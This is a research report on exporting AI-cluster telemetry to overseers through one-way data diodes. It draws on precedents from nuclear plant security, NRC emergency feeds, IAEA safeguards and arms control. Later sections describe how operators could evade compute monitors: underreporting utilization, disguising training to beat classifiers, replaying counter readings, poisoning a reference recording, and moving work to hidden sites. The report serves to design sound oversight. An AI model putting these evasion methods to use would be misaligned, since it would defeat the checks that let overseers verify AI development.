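The NCSC advises that when an attack forces a plant to disconnect from the outside world, the owner may be able to leave a diode running so that logs and readings keep coming out. It suggests extra checks during this time to make sure the incoming values stay within expected ranges. This advice would be especially useful for AI oversight. If a training cluster were attacked, its operator would have good reason to cut its two-way links, and an overseer would particularly want to know what was going on. A diode would give the operator less reason to cut the overseer off as well.

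Changes to US nuclear regulation may reduce the role of diodes. In June 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed new security rules intended to reduce the burden on owners, and its *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) included a second revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71. The draft guide for a wider range of reactors, issued the same month, states that owners "may" use diodes to limit a network's boundary. This wording is weaker than the 2022 draft's preference for hardware, although the two guides support different regulations.

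The same guide suggests that owners may need to analyze whether the connection to a cybersecurity operations center, which watches a plant's systems in real time, could give attackers a way in. An AI overseer's office would present the same risk if it had a two-way connection to the cluster.

### How good is the evidence that diodes prevent attacks?

The most impressive figure comes from a vendor's brochure. Owl Cyber Defense (2019) cites a US Department of Homeland Security paper on seven ways to defend industrial control systems. The department concluded that the seven measures together, which include approved-software lists, better login management and secure remote access, would have prevented 98% of the incidents its response team handled in 2014 and 2015. The figure doesn't show how much diodes would have contributed. It is also a judgment made after the fact, not a comparison of plants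 with and without diodes.

The advisory committee gave three examples of its own, drawn from news reports: an intruder changing chemical settings at a Florida city's water system, hackers getting into networks at the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, and a backdoor in a widely used firewall product. The firewall case is the most relevant because it shows that a security device can itself give attackers a way in. None of the three shows how a plant with a diode would have fared under a similar attack.

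Adoption by US reactors is limited evidence that one-way links work. Sampson calls one-way hardware "a proven approach" for existing reactors but gives no incident figures. If every operating US reactor has the hardware, there are none without it to serve as a comparison. Comparing reactors with other plants wouldn't help much either, since reactors also have armed guards, vetted staff and strict control over changes. *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, from the nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, describes some critical systems as having an air gap instead, so the protected systems at US plants don't all use the same defense.

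Use elsewhere is patchier. Scott called diodes "seldom-used" in industrial control in 2015. T&D World's *NERC Recognizes Security of Unidirectional Communications*, written from a vendor's point of view, reports Waterfall gateways at many conventional power plants, most North American nuclear utilities, and some oil, gas and water companies. There are enough industrial sites that both descriptions could be accurate. Where regulators reward diodes, some owners may also have bought them to reduce paperwork, which would make their purchases weak evidence that they thought diodes were safer.

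A diode closes the route it is installed on, and establishing this doesn't require an incident database. But evidence is missing on how often attackers would have used that route, and how often they would have found another one.

Costs are uncertain too. Scott puts the price of an industrial gateway at over $100,000, which would hardly matter to the owner of a cluster that costs billions. The larger expense is probably labor, because staff have to bring in updates by other means and keep checking for connections that bypass the diode. A plant's owner could measure this labor cost fairly easily, and publishing the result would help anyone planning a similar link for a cluster.

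### What the diode left unsolved

NRC staff state in the 2022 draft that a diode alone is not adequate protection. The agency's 2026 draft guide lists five kinds of route to a digital device: physical access, wired connections, wireless connections, the supply chain, and portable media or mobile devices. An outward-facing diode closes only the wired route, and only on the cable on which it is installed.

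Removable media is the most obvious problem. When staff can no longer send files into a control system over the network, they carry them in on USB drives and laptops. The NCSC gives the example of an infected laptop that spreads malware after someone connects it to a production network. A diode could make such an infection more likely if it leads people to carry in more devices.

Software updates create much of this traffic. A diode that blocks attackers also blocks fixes for newly discovered flaws. Under the 2022 draft, owners of equipment behind a diode may bring in updates by another route if several different measures ensure that the update contains no known malware and that nobody alters it on the way. These checks can't catch unidentified malware or flaws the supplier introduced by accident. Owners may also be tempted to delay updates because the process is laborious, which would leave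 known weaknesses in place.

Remote repair is harder to combine with a diode because an engineer has to send data in to change a setting or test a machine. When outside support is necessary, the NCSC recommends having the engineer connect to an intermediate computer that relays the session to the plant, and switching the connection on only when someone needs it. This is much safer than exposing a control system to the internet, but it is still an inbound path. A plant that allows it is only as well protected as that connection, even if it exports its readings through a diode.

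Owners may want to make the link two-way by adding a second diode facing the opposite direction. Each diode would still pass data in only one direction, but together they would let outsiders send requests in and get answers back. The NCSC calls it an "anti-pattern" to install a pair of diodes and rely on software on the trusted side to handle whatever arrives. An attacker could send that software a malicious file, just as they could over an ordinary connection.

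Demand for return connections is likely to grow, because running a reactor remotely saves money on staff and a strict one-way boundary makes that impossible. In its slides *Cybersecurity Enhancements*, the NRC warns that remote access and autonomous operation could "jeopardize" today's perimeter-based security. The agency is studying zero-trust designs, which check every user and device wherever they are. Sandia National Laboratories (2026) contrasts existing reactors, which rely on physical isolation, with a newer approach that would allow wireless connections and remote operation.

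The NRC's guide may already have become more flexible. As the advisory committee summarized it in 2021, the guide barred less secure systems from starting communications with more secure ones. The 2022 draft kept the one-way flow out of the two innermost levels but allowed exceptions to the ban on starting communications, each with a full justification and risk analysis. An AI operator and its overseer should expect similar requests, such as for a return connection to restart a failed logging program from outside, which will seem like a small and reasonable exception at the time.

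Plants deal with many of these problems by inspection. The 2022 draft describes a walkdown in which staff trace every communication cable from each protected device to its end, looking for connections that don't appear in the records. They also examine supporting systems such as power, ventilation and fire suppression. Where tracing a cable by hand is impractical, they can use electronic tests. Plants have to keep track of everything around the diode permanently, though the diode itself may need little attention.

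### How a training cluster differs from a power plant

The biggest difference is that a cluster holds valuable secrets, while a plant's readings are seldom secret. The NCSC notes that industrial sites commonly put availability ahead of confidentiality. It still recommends encrypting data that crosses the boundary, because attackers could use it to work out how to disrupt the plant. The NRC's levels are designed to block incoming attacks, so a reactor's good record under them would be very little evidence of how well a cluster could keep its weights from getting out.

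Plants also change slowly. The same kinds of sensors may report the same kinds of values for years, which makes it practical to define valid records precisely and block everything else. The NCSC says unusual activity is also easier to spot in industrial systems because their processes are fairly static and repetitive. AI developers change their training software, hardware and methods far more often, and each change could alter the logs. A strict filter would then reject legitimate records until somebody updated it, and loosening it would leave more room for hidden data. If the filter sits on the cluster's side, someone also has to bring each revision inside and check it.

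A diode may do less for a cluster's overall security than for a nuclear plant's. One-way hardware can separate a nuclear plant's whole protected network from the outside. A cluster needs a steady supply of code, training data and instructions from researchers, so a diode on the oversight link wouldn't isolate it as fully.

The people at the receiving end have different motives too. A plant usually exports readings to its own office staff or to a supplier hired to look after its machines. Everyone wants the readings to be right. An AI operator might gain from misleading its overseer, and industrial experience with replica servers gives little guidance on how to handle that. (Regulators that receive live readings from plants are a closer precedent.)

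The comparison with industrial plants works best for power and cooling. Large datacenters run these systems with industrial control equipment, and their meters produce much the same kind of regular, numerical readings as a plant's sensors. An operator could use existing products and a fairly strict filter to export these readings to a replica. Logs from the training software would be more revealing and harder to filter, and no comparable industrial record shows that a plant-style link would be safe for them.

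## How have inspectors received live data from sites they do not control?

Since at least the early 1990s, nuclear regulators and inspectors have received live readings from plants they do not run. As in AI oversight, the organization they are checking supplies the data. The US system for reactors uses a two-way connection, and international inspectors use data feeds alongside seals, visits and accounts of nuclear material, so the nuclear experience is not a trial of an outbound diode.

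### What a reactor sends in an emergency

During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) got its readings over a voice line. According to the NRC's August 2022 guide *Emergency Response Data System*, reading out numbers took too long, people made too many errors, and a wrong figure could keep experts busy for hours on a problem that didn't exist.

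The Emergency Response Data System (ERDS) sends the readings automatically from a plant's computer to the NRC's operations center. It began in 1991 as a voluntary program, and federal rules now require it at every operating nuclear power plant. The owner must switch it on as soon as possible after declaring an "alert" or a more serious emergency, and within an hour. The plant then sends a new set of values every 15 seconds.

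The NRC decided what its role in an accident would be before choosing which data to collect. Its main role is to make sure the plant's owner gives sound advice about protecting people nearby, so it asks for readings on the reactor core and its cooling, the containment building, any release of radioactivity, and the wind that would carry it. An AI overseer could sensibly define its role first too, because it could easily request every available log and still be unable to answer its question.

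Each value has a quality tag that marks it as good, suspect, bad or entered by hand, among other states. The NRC also keeps a library of notes on what each reading means. In one sample entry, a water tank's gauge shows 0% when 245,000 gallons remain, because the gauge covers only the part of the tank in normal use. Without the note, an analyst might think the tank was empty. Owners have 30 days to report a change to these notes. A cluster's logs would need similar notes, updated much more often.

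ERDS has a two-way connection to the NRC. Plants originally sent the data by modem, but the NRC's *Proposed Generic Communication; Emergency Response Data System Upgrade* (2009) announced a move to virtual private networks, which are encrypted connections over the internet. The plant's computer sends a connection request, and the NRC's computer accepts it and signals when it is ready for data. The NRC's computer can later send commands to suspend, resume or stop the transmission. The NRC cannot start a connection, which gives an attacker fewer opportunities. But once the plant has connected, someone who had taken over the NRC's end could send hostile replies.

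The NRC's guide requires "appropriate isolation devices" where the feed meets a safety system, and it places the NRC's equipment in a buffer network at the edge of the plant's network. The guide doesn't mention a diode, but all operating US reactors have committed to one-way hardware between their protected networks and the outside, so the readings probably cross a diode before they reach the buffer network and then leave over the two-way link. A training cluster could use the same arrangement, with a diode to protect the cluster and ordinary software that resends lost data between the buffer network and the overseer.

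A bigger problem for AI oversight is that the owner decides when the feed starts. The owner declares the emergency and its computer opens the connection, and the rules don't require any readings from before that moment. This works when the owner wants help with an accident, but an operator hiding a forbidden training run would not announce it. The NRC encourages plants to transmit all the time, so that nobody has to remember to start the feed in a crisis. For an AI cluster, continuous transmission would have to be compulsory.

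In an emergency, the NRC relies on a telephone line as well as the ERDS feed. It requires plant owners to staff the line because ERDS doesn't carry information such as how plant workers are responding. The NRC also tests each plant's ERDS link every quarter.

Vermont's dispute with the NRC shows why the rules should also state when a feed ends. States near a plant can see its ERDS data by agreement with the NRC. After the Vermont Yankee reactor closed, its owner, Entergy, shut off the feed. The state objected that the spent fuel stored there could still cause a radiological accident, according to The Commons' *Feds say Entergy can pull plug on VY alert system*. The NRC's commissioners unanimously rejected the state's appeal. *Emergency Response Data System (ERDS)* (Alemu, 2016) cites the decision as confirming that permanently closed plants are exempt. The same question could arise at an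 AI cluster where a training run has finished but the weights are still stored on site.

### Instruments that belong to the inspectors

Under a system known as safeguards, IAEA inspectors check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Because a government may be trying to deceive them, they normally prefer their own cameras, radiation detectors and electronic seals to the plant's equipment. Many of the agency's instruments run unattended between visits, and some send their data to its headquarters.

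An instrument that spends months in somebody else's building needs a sealed housing that shows whether anyone has opened it. It should also digitally sign its data before the data leaves the housing, so that inspectors can detect any change made in transit, and encrypt the data so that only the intended recipients can read it. The seal matters at least as much as the cryptography, because anyone who can open the instrument and change what it measures can make it produce valid signatures on false readings.

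The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, describes several sites where remote transmission is in use or planned. The agency approved it for routine use at power reactors in the United Arab Emirates. A spent-fuel store at Chornobyl in Ukraine already relies on it, and a fuel factory under construction in Japan would use it extensively under a draft plan.

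The best evidence that remote monitoring is worth having comes from Ukraine. The IAEA reports that its remote and unattended systems played a vital role in tracking nuclear material at facilities where inspectors' physical access was affected. An AI overseer might also lose access, for example during a diplomatic dispute, but sensors already in place would keep sending some information for as long as the operator left them connected.

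The agency also reports that its cameras, detectors, unattended monitors and electronic seals were available more than 99.9% of the time, which it credits to spare components and preventive maintenance. It calculates availability as one minus the ratio of system failures to system uses. This figure counts breakdowns, so it doesn't show how often a determined state could fool a working instrument.

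Collecting more data also creates more work for inspectors. The IAEA has authorized deep-learning software to review camera images at seven facilities in Canada, and reports that the software substantially reduces the time inspectors spend on the images.

"Expand the use of remote monitoring" is among the goals in the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, but visits remain central. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. (A newer report, covering 2025, went to the agency's board in June 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*.)

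### Copying the operator's own instruments

Inspectors can't always install their own instruments. Some equipment, such as cranes and weighing scales, has no room for a second device, and the cost can also be prohibitive (Thomas, 2016, *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context*). According to the European Commission's summary of *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, safeguards normally depend on measurements fully independent of the operator's, but inspectors and operators may sometimes need to share measurements.

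The Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) gives inspectors a signed copy of the data from the operator's instrument. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, developed it with Euratom, the European Commission's nuclear inspectorate. *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation* (Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues) describes a box about the size of a deck of cards that fits into the instrument's cable. The operator's wires run straight through it, so the instrument keeps working even if the box loses power.

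Inside the box, electronics copy the signals travelling in both directions along the cable, including any commands to the instrument. The copy crosses an isolation barrier whose circuits pass signals only one way. A small computer on the other side timestamps, signs and encrypts the data, then sends it to the inspectors. The computer also sends them regular signals to show that it is still running.

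The barrier acts as a very short one-way link: by design, nothing on the inspectors' side can put a signal on the operator's cable. But beyond the barrier, the box sends its data over TCP, which needs replies. Someone who broke into the inspectors' computer could try to attack the computer in the box, though the barrier would still separate them from the instrument. An AI operator would probably want a diode after the box as well, because outsiders could otherwise reach the signing computer inside the cluster.

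The signature protects the data only from the box onward. If someone rigs the scale, the box will sign the wrong weight. Thomas and colleagues recommend placing the box close to the sensor, which leaves less cable to interfere with. Their prototype also could not detect when the operator's cable was unplugged. The heartbeats would have continued without any readings, as they would if nobody were using the scale. The design that Thomas presented in December 2016 could detect a disconnected cable, but it did not yet have a case that would reveal tampering.

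Sandia and Euratom tested two of the boxes at the Springfields nuclear fuel plant in England. One copied data from a barcode scanner and the other from a weighing scale, at a gateway where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride enter and leave. Thomas, Hymel and colleagues report in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that over nine months the boxes copied 698 scans and 663 weighings, all of which matched the operator's records. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant.

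This is good evidence that inspectors can copy an operator's data accurately without disturbing the work. But the trial covered only about five events a day, and 1,361 correct copies can't rule out an error rate of around 0.2%. The plant was also cooperating, and the trial used the operator's records as the standard for accuracy, so it didn't test whether the boxes would expose an operator who was cheating.

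Having two instruments helps with that second problem. Thomas and colleagues found that combining the two streams gave a fuller account of what had happened at the gateway. The scanner identifies each cylinder and the scale weighs it, so an operator who wanted to hide a shipment would have to falsify both records consistently. At least 35 scans had no matching weighing. The cause may be harmless, such as someone scanning a label twice, but an inspector could ask about the discrepancy.

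EDAS does not seem to have moved beyond trials. Sandia was talking to vendors at the end of 2016, and an IAEA research plan had listed secure ways of using operators' instruments as highly urgent, but there is no public sign of a commercial product or routine use. Thomas presented EDAS as a complement to independent instruments, not a replacement.

### Seals, visits and accounts

A sensor covers only the place where it is installed, so inspectors need other evidence about everything else. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, even if the camera watching it failed. In 2021, IAEA inspectors verified about 27,900 seals. About 275 inspectors regularly do this and other checks on site.

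Inspectors also check whether the quantities add up. The basic calculation is simple:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 520 left. If a measurement finds 512, inspectors have to work out whether measurement error could explain the missing 8 kilograms. The IAEA routinely does a statistical version of this check for plants that handle nuclear material in bulk and hold or process more than one "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb. It compares the state's declarations with its own measurements, including laboratory analysis of samples.

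Seals and accounts would not reveal a secret plant with no declared material. To look for such plants, the agency studies satellite images and trade information, and collects environmental samples that can contain traces of undeclared nuclear work. Similarly, a live feed from a declared AI cluster would not reveal that the operator was training a forbidden model at another site, even if the feed were completely accurate.

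All of these methods depend on the state allowing them. In March 2026 the head of the IAEA told the agency's board that Iran had let inspectors into facilities unaffected by the attacks of June 2025, but had withheld reports and access that its safeguards agreement required (IAEA, 2026). A diode wouldn't have helped, because a government that turns inspectors away can also disconnect the diode. Inspectors can still report the refusal, which puts pressure on the state if other governments have agreed in advance how they will respond.

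Much of this would carry over to AI. Inspectors could count chips, seal racks and cables, and visit to check that a power meter is still measuring the right thing. They could also account for computing time much as they account for nuclear material, because declared jobs and idle time should add up to all the hours that the chips were available. But a gap in a cluster's records would be much harder to repair, because computing time leaves nothing to weigh, whereas an inspector who missed readings at a nuclear plant can still weigh the uranium. The overseer would therefore depend more on evidence saved at the time, which would make a reliable feed more valuable.

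### Disarmament data and the problem of secrets

Data diodes have a history in arms control, though vendors may have exaggerated it. OPSWAT claims that they "were first used to share nuclear disarmament data between adversaries". Sandia National Laboratories gives a more modest account of its own work in *One-way network link keeps systems secure*. Curt Nilsen, a manager there, was working on ways to monitor nuclear material for arms control. He built an optical one-way link to make unclassified information available to people on both classified and unclassified computer systems.

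Sandia National Laboratories says that both kinds of user needed access for physical monitoring or treaty verification. Its account therefore links one early diode to arms control, but does not support the claim that rival states exchanged data through it. After a summer student found the original device too slow, a faster version followed, and Owl Computing Technologies licensed the technology in 1998.

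Arms control is also relevant to AI because the objects under inspection are themselves secret. Detailed measurements of a warhead could reveal how it works, whereas the weight of a uranium cylinder reveals very little. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) explains that treaties have historically relied on fairly simple ways of counting warheads because more sophisticated analysis could expose secrets to the other side's inspectors. One proposed solution is an information barrier, a system that analyzes sensitive measurements without showing them to the inspector. It typically needs custom hardware that both sides would have to trust.

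The experience of nuclear inspectors and industrial plants is a better guide to exporting a training cluster's power and cooling readings than to exporting its training logs. For the logs, the arms control precedent would suggest starting with simple counts and asking for more detail only where the counts leave an important question unanswered.

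## What would overseers want to receive, and what could it tell them?

If a law applies to training runs above a certain size, an overseer may need little more than a count of the chips and a record of how heavily they were used. Enforcing a rule about what people may do with a model requires much more detailed evidence, which would also reveal more of the operator's secrets.

### Which checks a data feed could support

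Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, an operator would first declare, in confidence, which large clusters it owns and what it runs on them. Because undeclared work could take place either on a known cluster or on a hidden one, the overseer would then make three checks:

1. **Declared uses.** Did the operator really do the work it declared, and did that work follow the rules?
2. **Undeclared uses of known clusters.** Did the declared clusters do any other large-scale work?
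3. **Hidden clusters.** Does the operator have large clusters that it never declared?

Exported telemetry would most help overseers detect undeclared uses of known clusters. They could compare how much work the chips did with how much the operator declared, and ask about any difference.

Telemetry would help less with checking declared uses. A power reading can confirm that the chips were busy when the operator says it was training a model, but not which model it was training or on what data. Baker and colleagues would check the model and data by rerunning random segments of the job on trusted chips. Somebody would also have to test the model to find out whether it follows the rules, and the link could carry only the results.

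Hidden clusters would send no feed, so Baker and colleagues suggest finding them by tracing chips from factory to disposal, along with whistleblower programs and intelligence work. A feed that listed serial numbers might help a little, because the overseer could compare the listed chips with those the operator had bought. Baker and colleagues expect a cheater to choose whichever violation the overseer is least likely to detect, so a very thorough feed might just push forbidden work to another site.

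### Chip counts, utilization and a legal threshold

The simplest useful telemetry is the number of chips running and their utilization, which is the share of their rated speed that they achieve. With the length of a job, these give an estimate of its total computation:

operations = chips × rated operations per second × utilization × seconds

If 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, train a model for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilization, they perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. At 12% utilization, they would perform about 9.3 × 10²⁵ in the same time.

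This difference could decide whether a law applies. From October 2023 until January 2025, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The run in the example passes that threshold at about 12.9% utilization. An operator that reported 12% instead of 40% would have avoided the requirement without lying about its chips or dates.

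Inspectors can count chips and check dates fairly easily, but utilization is harder to determine. Baker and colleagues report that it can range from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. It also has two definitions. Developers often have chips recompute intermediate results because fetching stored copies would take longer. "Hardware" utilization counts these repeated operations and "model" utilization doesn't, so a law that sets a utilization threshold should specify which definition applies.

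Baker and colleagues propose a method called compute accounting, which doesn't require the overseer to believe the reported utilization. One version assumes that the operator uses its chips efficiently, and works out how many chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (rated operations per hour × achievable utilization)

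The cluster in the example ran for 216 million chip-hours. If the operator declares 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations and the overseer believes 40% utilization was achievable, the declared work accounts for about 65 million of those chip-hours. The operator would have to explain the other 151 million.

An honest operator with badly tuned software might struggle to do so. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on what operators achieve in practice, and perhaps giving the operator technical help to reach that level. Two other versions of compute accounting use physical measurements. The overseer can estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw, or check whether the pattern of power and traffic matches the declared work.

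All three versions leave a margin of error, and even a small margin in a very large cluster is a lot of computing. In the example cluster, an unexplained 5% equals the computing of 5,000 chips, enough for the kind of large-scale work that Baker and colleagues want overseers to catch.

Chip counts reveal little that a competitor could use. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile state could use a list of clusters to pick military targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Utilization is probably more commercially sensitive, because it would show rivals how efficiently the operator trains its models.

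### Power and network traffic

Overseers can check the operator's figures against power readings, since a meter can sit outside the operator's computers. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard meters could cover a whole datacenter, but the overseer would then have to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. Metering each chip would be more accurate, but might require altering the servers and installing thousands of devices.

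Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such sensors offline, partly so that the sensors can't easily send data to the overseer, and partly so that the overseer can't easily message many sensors at once, perhaps to aid sabotage. Inspectors could read the logs on site. An outward-facing diode would block incoming messages and save inspectors many trips to the site, but the operator would still want a limit on what the sensors could send.

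What power data reveals depends on how often the meter takes a reading. Hourly averages would show when the cluster was busy and roughly how big its jobs were. Much faster readings may expose the model itself. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites attacks that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals that the hardware gave off. An operator would therefore have good reason to insist that very fast measurements stay inside the building.

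Network volume, which measures how much data passes between servers but not what the data contains, is a promising way to distinguish training from inference (running a trained model). During training, servers that hold copies of a model must repeatedly combine their updates, whereas copies that answer users' requests can work separately.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured about 1 gigabyte per second of traffic between two servers during training, and about 10 kilobytes per second during inference. Generating images took more, up to about 700 kilobytes per second, but stayed under the 1-megabyte-per-second limit they tested. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit, so an overseer would have to allow for these spikes.

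Their cluster had only four chips, but they roughly estimate that the gap is at least as wide for a model with 671 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). They see better methods for training with less communication as the main threat. One existing method cut the traffic between their servers from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. They report that the limit was still effective against this method, though a future one might do better.

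Traffic volume could also reveal the size of a secret model. For the 671-billion-parameter model, Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that a server would send and receive about 1.3 terabytes at each training step. A competitor who saw the traffic and knew how long a step took could reverse this calculation to estimate the model's size.

### Job records, alerts, hashes and full logs

**Job records** show who ran a job, on how many chips and for how long. An overseer could use them to divide a cluster's total computation among its projects, as it would need to if a threshold applied to each training run separately. Records from several sites could also help it spot a run that the operator had split between them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that cloud companies already have billing information and basic technical data on hardware use. When an AI company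 trains on its own cluster, however, no independent cloud company keeps these records, so the overseer has to rely on the operator's own account. Job records also expose customer names, project sizes and perhaps the timing of an unannounced model.

**Safety-monitor alerts** come from software that monitors a model for signs of misuse, such as fraud. They can help overseers check compliance with rules about how a model is used, which chip counts and power readings can't do. But an alert might contain part of a user's conversation or reveal how the detector works, so an operator could export only the time and category of each alert. Regularly exporting a count of the conversations checked could also show that nobody had switched the monitor off.

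**Hash commitments** expose almost no secrets, but the overseer also learns almost nothing from them alone about what the cluster has been doing. In Cankaya's design, they become useful when the overseer challenges the operator on a random sample of them.

**Full logs** might contain training code, training data, checkpoints and users' requests. Overseers could use them to answer almost any question, including ones nobody thought of in advance, but exporting them would hand over much of what the operator's security staff are trying to protect. Baker and colleagues want operators to declare weights, data and code, but only through systems that run agreed tests and release very little besides the results. Cankaya would not let confidential data leave the facility even if encrypted. Full logs therefore seem unsuitable for the link, however good the diode is.

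### Can telemetry distinguish training from inference?

Many proposed rules would restrict training while allowing inference, so an overseer would want to know which one a cluster is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that one plausible clue, the numerical precision the chips use, is unlikely to be reliable. The paper suggests watching for repeated changes to the weights in memory instead, but estimates that this could take up to three years to develop.

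Workload classification means sorting jobs by type. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) separates it from compute accounting and from detailed verification, which aims to confirm particular properties of a job without direct access to its code or data.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues argued that cloud companies could probably identify large training runs, and estimate how much computing they used, from non-confidential data that the companies mostly already had. Verifying more detailed properties, such as the type of training data, required direct access to customers' code and data. Heim and colleagues listed deliberate evasion as an unsolved problem, and several experiments in 2026 have tested it.

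Rahman and Tajdari took readings once a second from nine counters built into NVIDIA chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

They then ran a five-round contest in which attackers disguised training and defenders retrained the classifier. In the last round, the attackers could study the classifier's inner workings, and they evaded it up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had already seen, but only 43% to 87% of the training runs that used a new disguise of this kind.

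These results are a reason to export the counters themselves instead of a verdict from a classifier inside the cluster. The overseer could then keep the classifier on its own side of the diode, where the operator would find it harder to study, and could improve it without sending anything into the cluster. The overseer could also run a better classifier on old readings.

The drawback is that the operator's software reads the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could invent the readings, or replay those from a permitted job while running a forbidden one. Rahman and Tajdari accept this. When the operator controls its own machines, their results depend on hardware that prevents tampering with the counters and signs the readings.

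Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the counters by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter for a whole site would be enough. They looked for a regular rise and fall in the site's power draw, which happens during training because thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second.

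Kimpson (2026) later took a different approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded the current to a chip during permitted work and had a program flag anything that looked different, so the program never needed an example of training.

| Study | Measurements | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters per chip, once a second | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% caught for the hardest new disguises; at least 99.6% when the training used several chips |
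| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip, 10 million times a second | 97% accuracy | At least 99% caught for three new disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site, 20 times a second | At least 96% caught | As few as 27% of five-minute periods caught, but 87% of such runs within a day |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip, about 200,000 times a second | At least 99.9% of five-second periods caught | At least 99.9% of five-second periods caught |

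Disguising training seems possible but inefficient. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28% to 69%. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguises that best hid training from the site's meter needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. These percentages are not directly comparable because the studies used different data and tests. A company in a close race with its competitors might find such losses unacceptable, though a government might not.

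The site meter has to be faster than a typical utility meter, but not very fast. Kimpson and colleagues found that it should take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector, and so might some kinds of inference. The biggest limitation is that the power data was simulated, because companies that own large sites keep their measurements private.

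Kimpson's method depends on a reference recording that contains only the declared work. With such a recording, the program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But an operator that secretly trains a model during the recording can make the program treat training as normal. In one test, adding just 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold made the program miss one form of hidden training completely. The program raised no alarm, and checking it with a sample of ordinary training would not have exposed the problem. An overseer should have its own staff on site while it makes the recording.

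False alarms would be a bigger problem in a large cluster. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the periods in which a chip was doing something else. If that rate held for 100,000 chips running inference, the classifier would wrongly flag about 3,000 at any moment. The overseer would have to look for groups of chips flagged together, which should be practical because large-scale training uses many chips at once.

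None of the hardware tests used more than eight chips at a time. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) also explored timing signals that might show how heavily a chip was being used, even if the overseer trusted neither the chip nor the computer around it. A trial on a working cluster with thousands of chips would be much better evidence than any of these, but an operator would have to agree to host it.

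### Monitoring software that operators can already install

Operators can already collect much of the coarser telemetry with the chip maker's own software. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional monitoring service for its datacenter chips. The service is now generally available and free to the chips' owners, operators and cloud tenants.

In NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service, an agent program on each server sends readings on utilization, power, temperature and errors to NVIDIA's cloud. Customers can view the readings on a dashboard and download an inventory of their chips. The service keeps the data for 365 days by default, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. For Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, it also uses attestation to confirm that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration.

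An overseer who wanted coarse totals could use most of this data, but the service sends it to NVIDIA and its customers, not to a regulator. The service also doesn't use hardware to make the transfer one-way. NVIDIA calls the agent "read-only", meaning that it collects data without changing the server's settings. TechSpot reports that NVIDIA can't use the software to disable chips or change how they behave.

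These limits are in software, and the underlying connection is an ordinary two-way one. NVIDIA's *Usage*, part of the agent's documentation, explains that the agent enrolls by exchanging one security token for another over an encrypted web connection. NVIDIA's servers must reply, so the connection is also an inbound path. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so operators can look for exploitable flaws, but they may not find all of them.

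The agent also has an offline mode for servers without network access, in which it writes its readings to files. An operator could plausibly send those files through a diode, so the agent would never have to connect to anything outside. The attestation check would be harder to adapt because it relies on an exchange with NVIDIA's verification service.

An overseer should also be cautious about the location data. TechSpot reports that the service can pinpoint where each chip is operating, which might discourage smuggling. But customers assign their own machines to the "compute zones" described in NVIDIA's user guide, so a zone label shows only where the operator says a chip is.

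### Are totals enough?

Cankaya thinks an overseer trying to catch covert AI development or use would need to know much more than the total computation used to train a model or the split between training and inference. His examples of rules that rival states might agree on include requiring approval for every AI system before use, keeping its written reasoning readable by humans, and banning uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns.

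Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is the use of an approved model for a banned purpose. Writing fraudulent emails takes about as much power and network traffic as writing honest ones, so totals would not distinguish the two. He therefore wants evidence that can identify every forward pass, which is a single run of data through a model.

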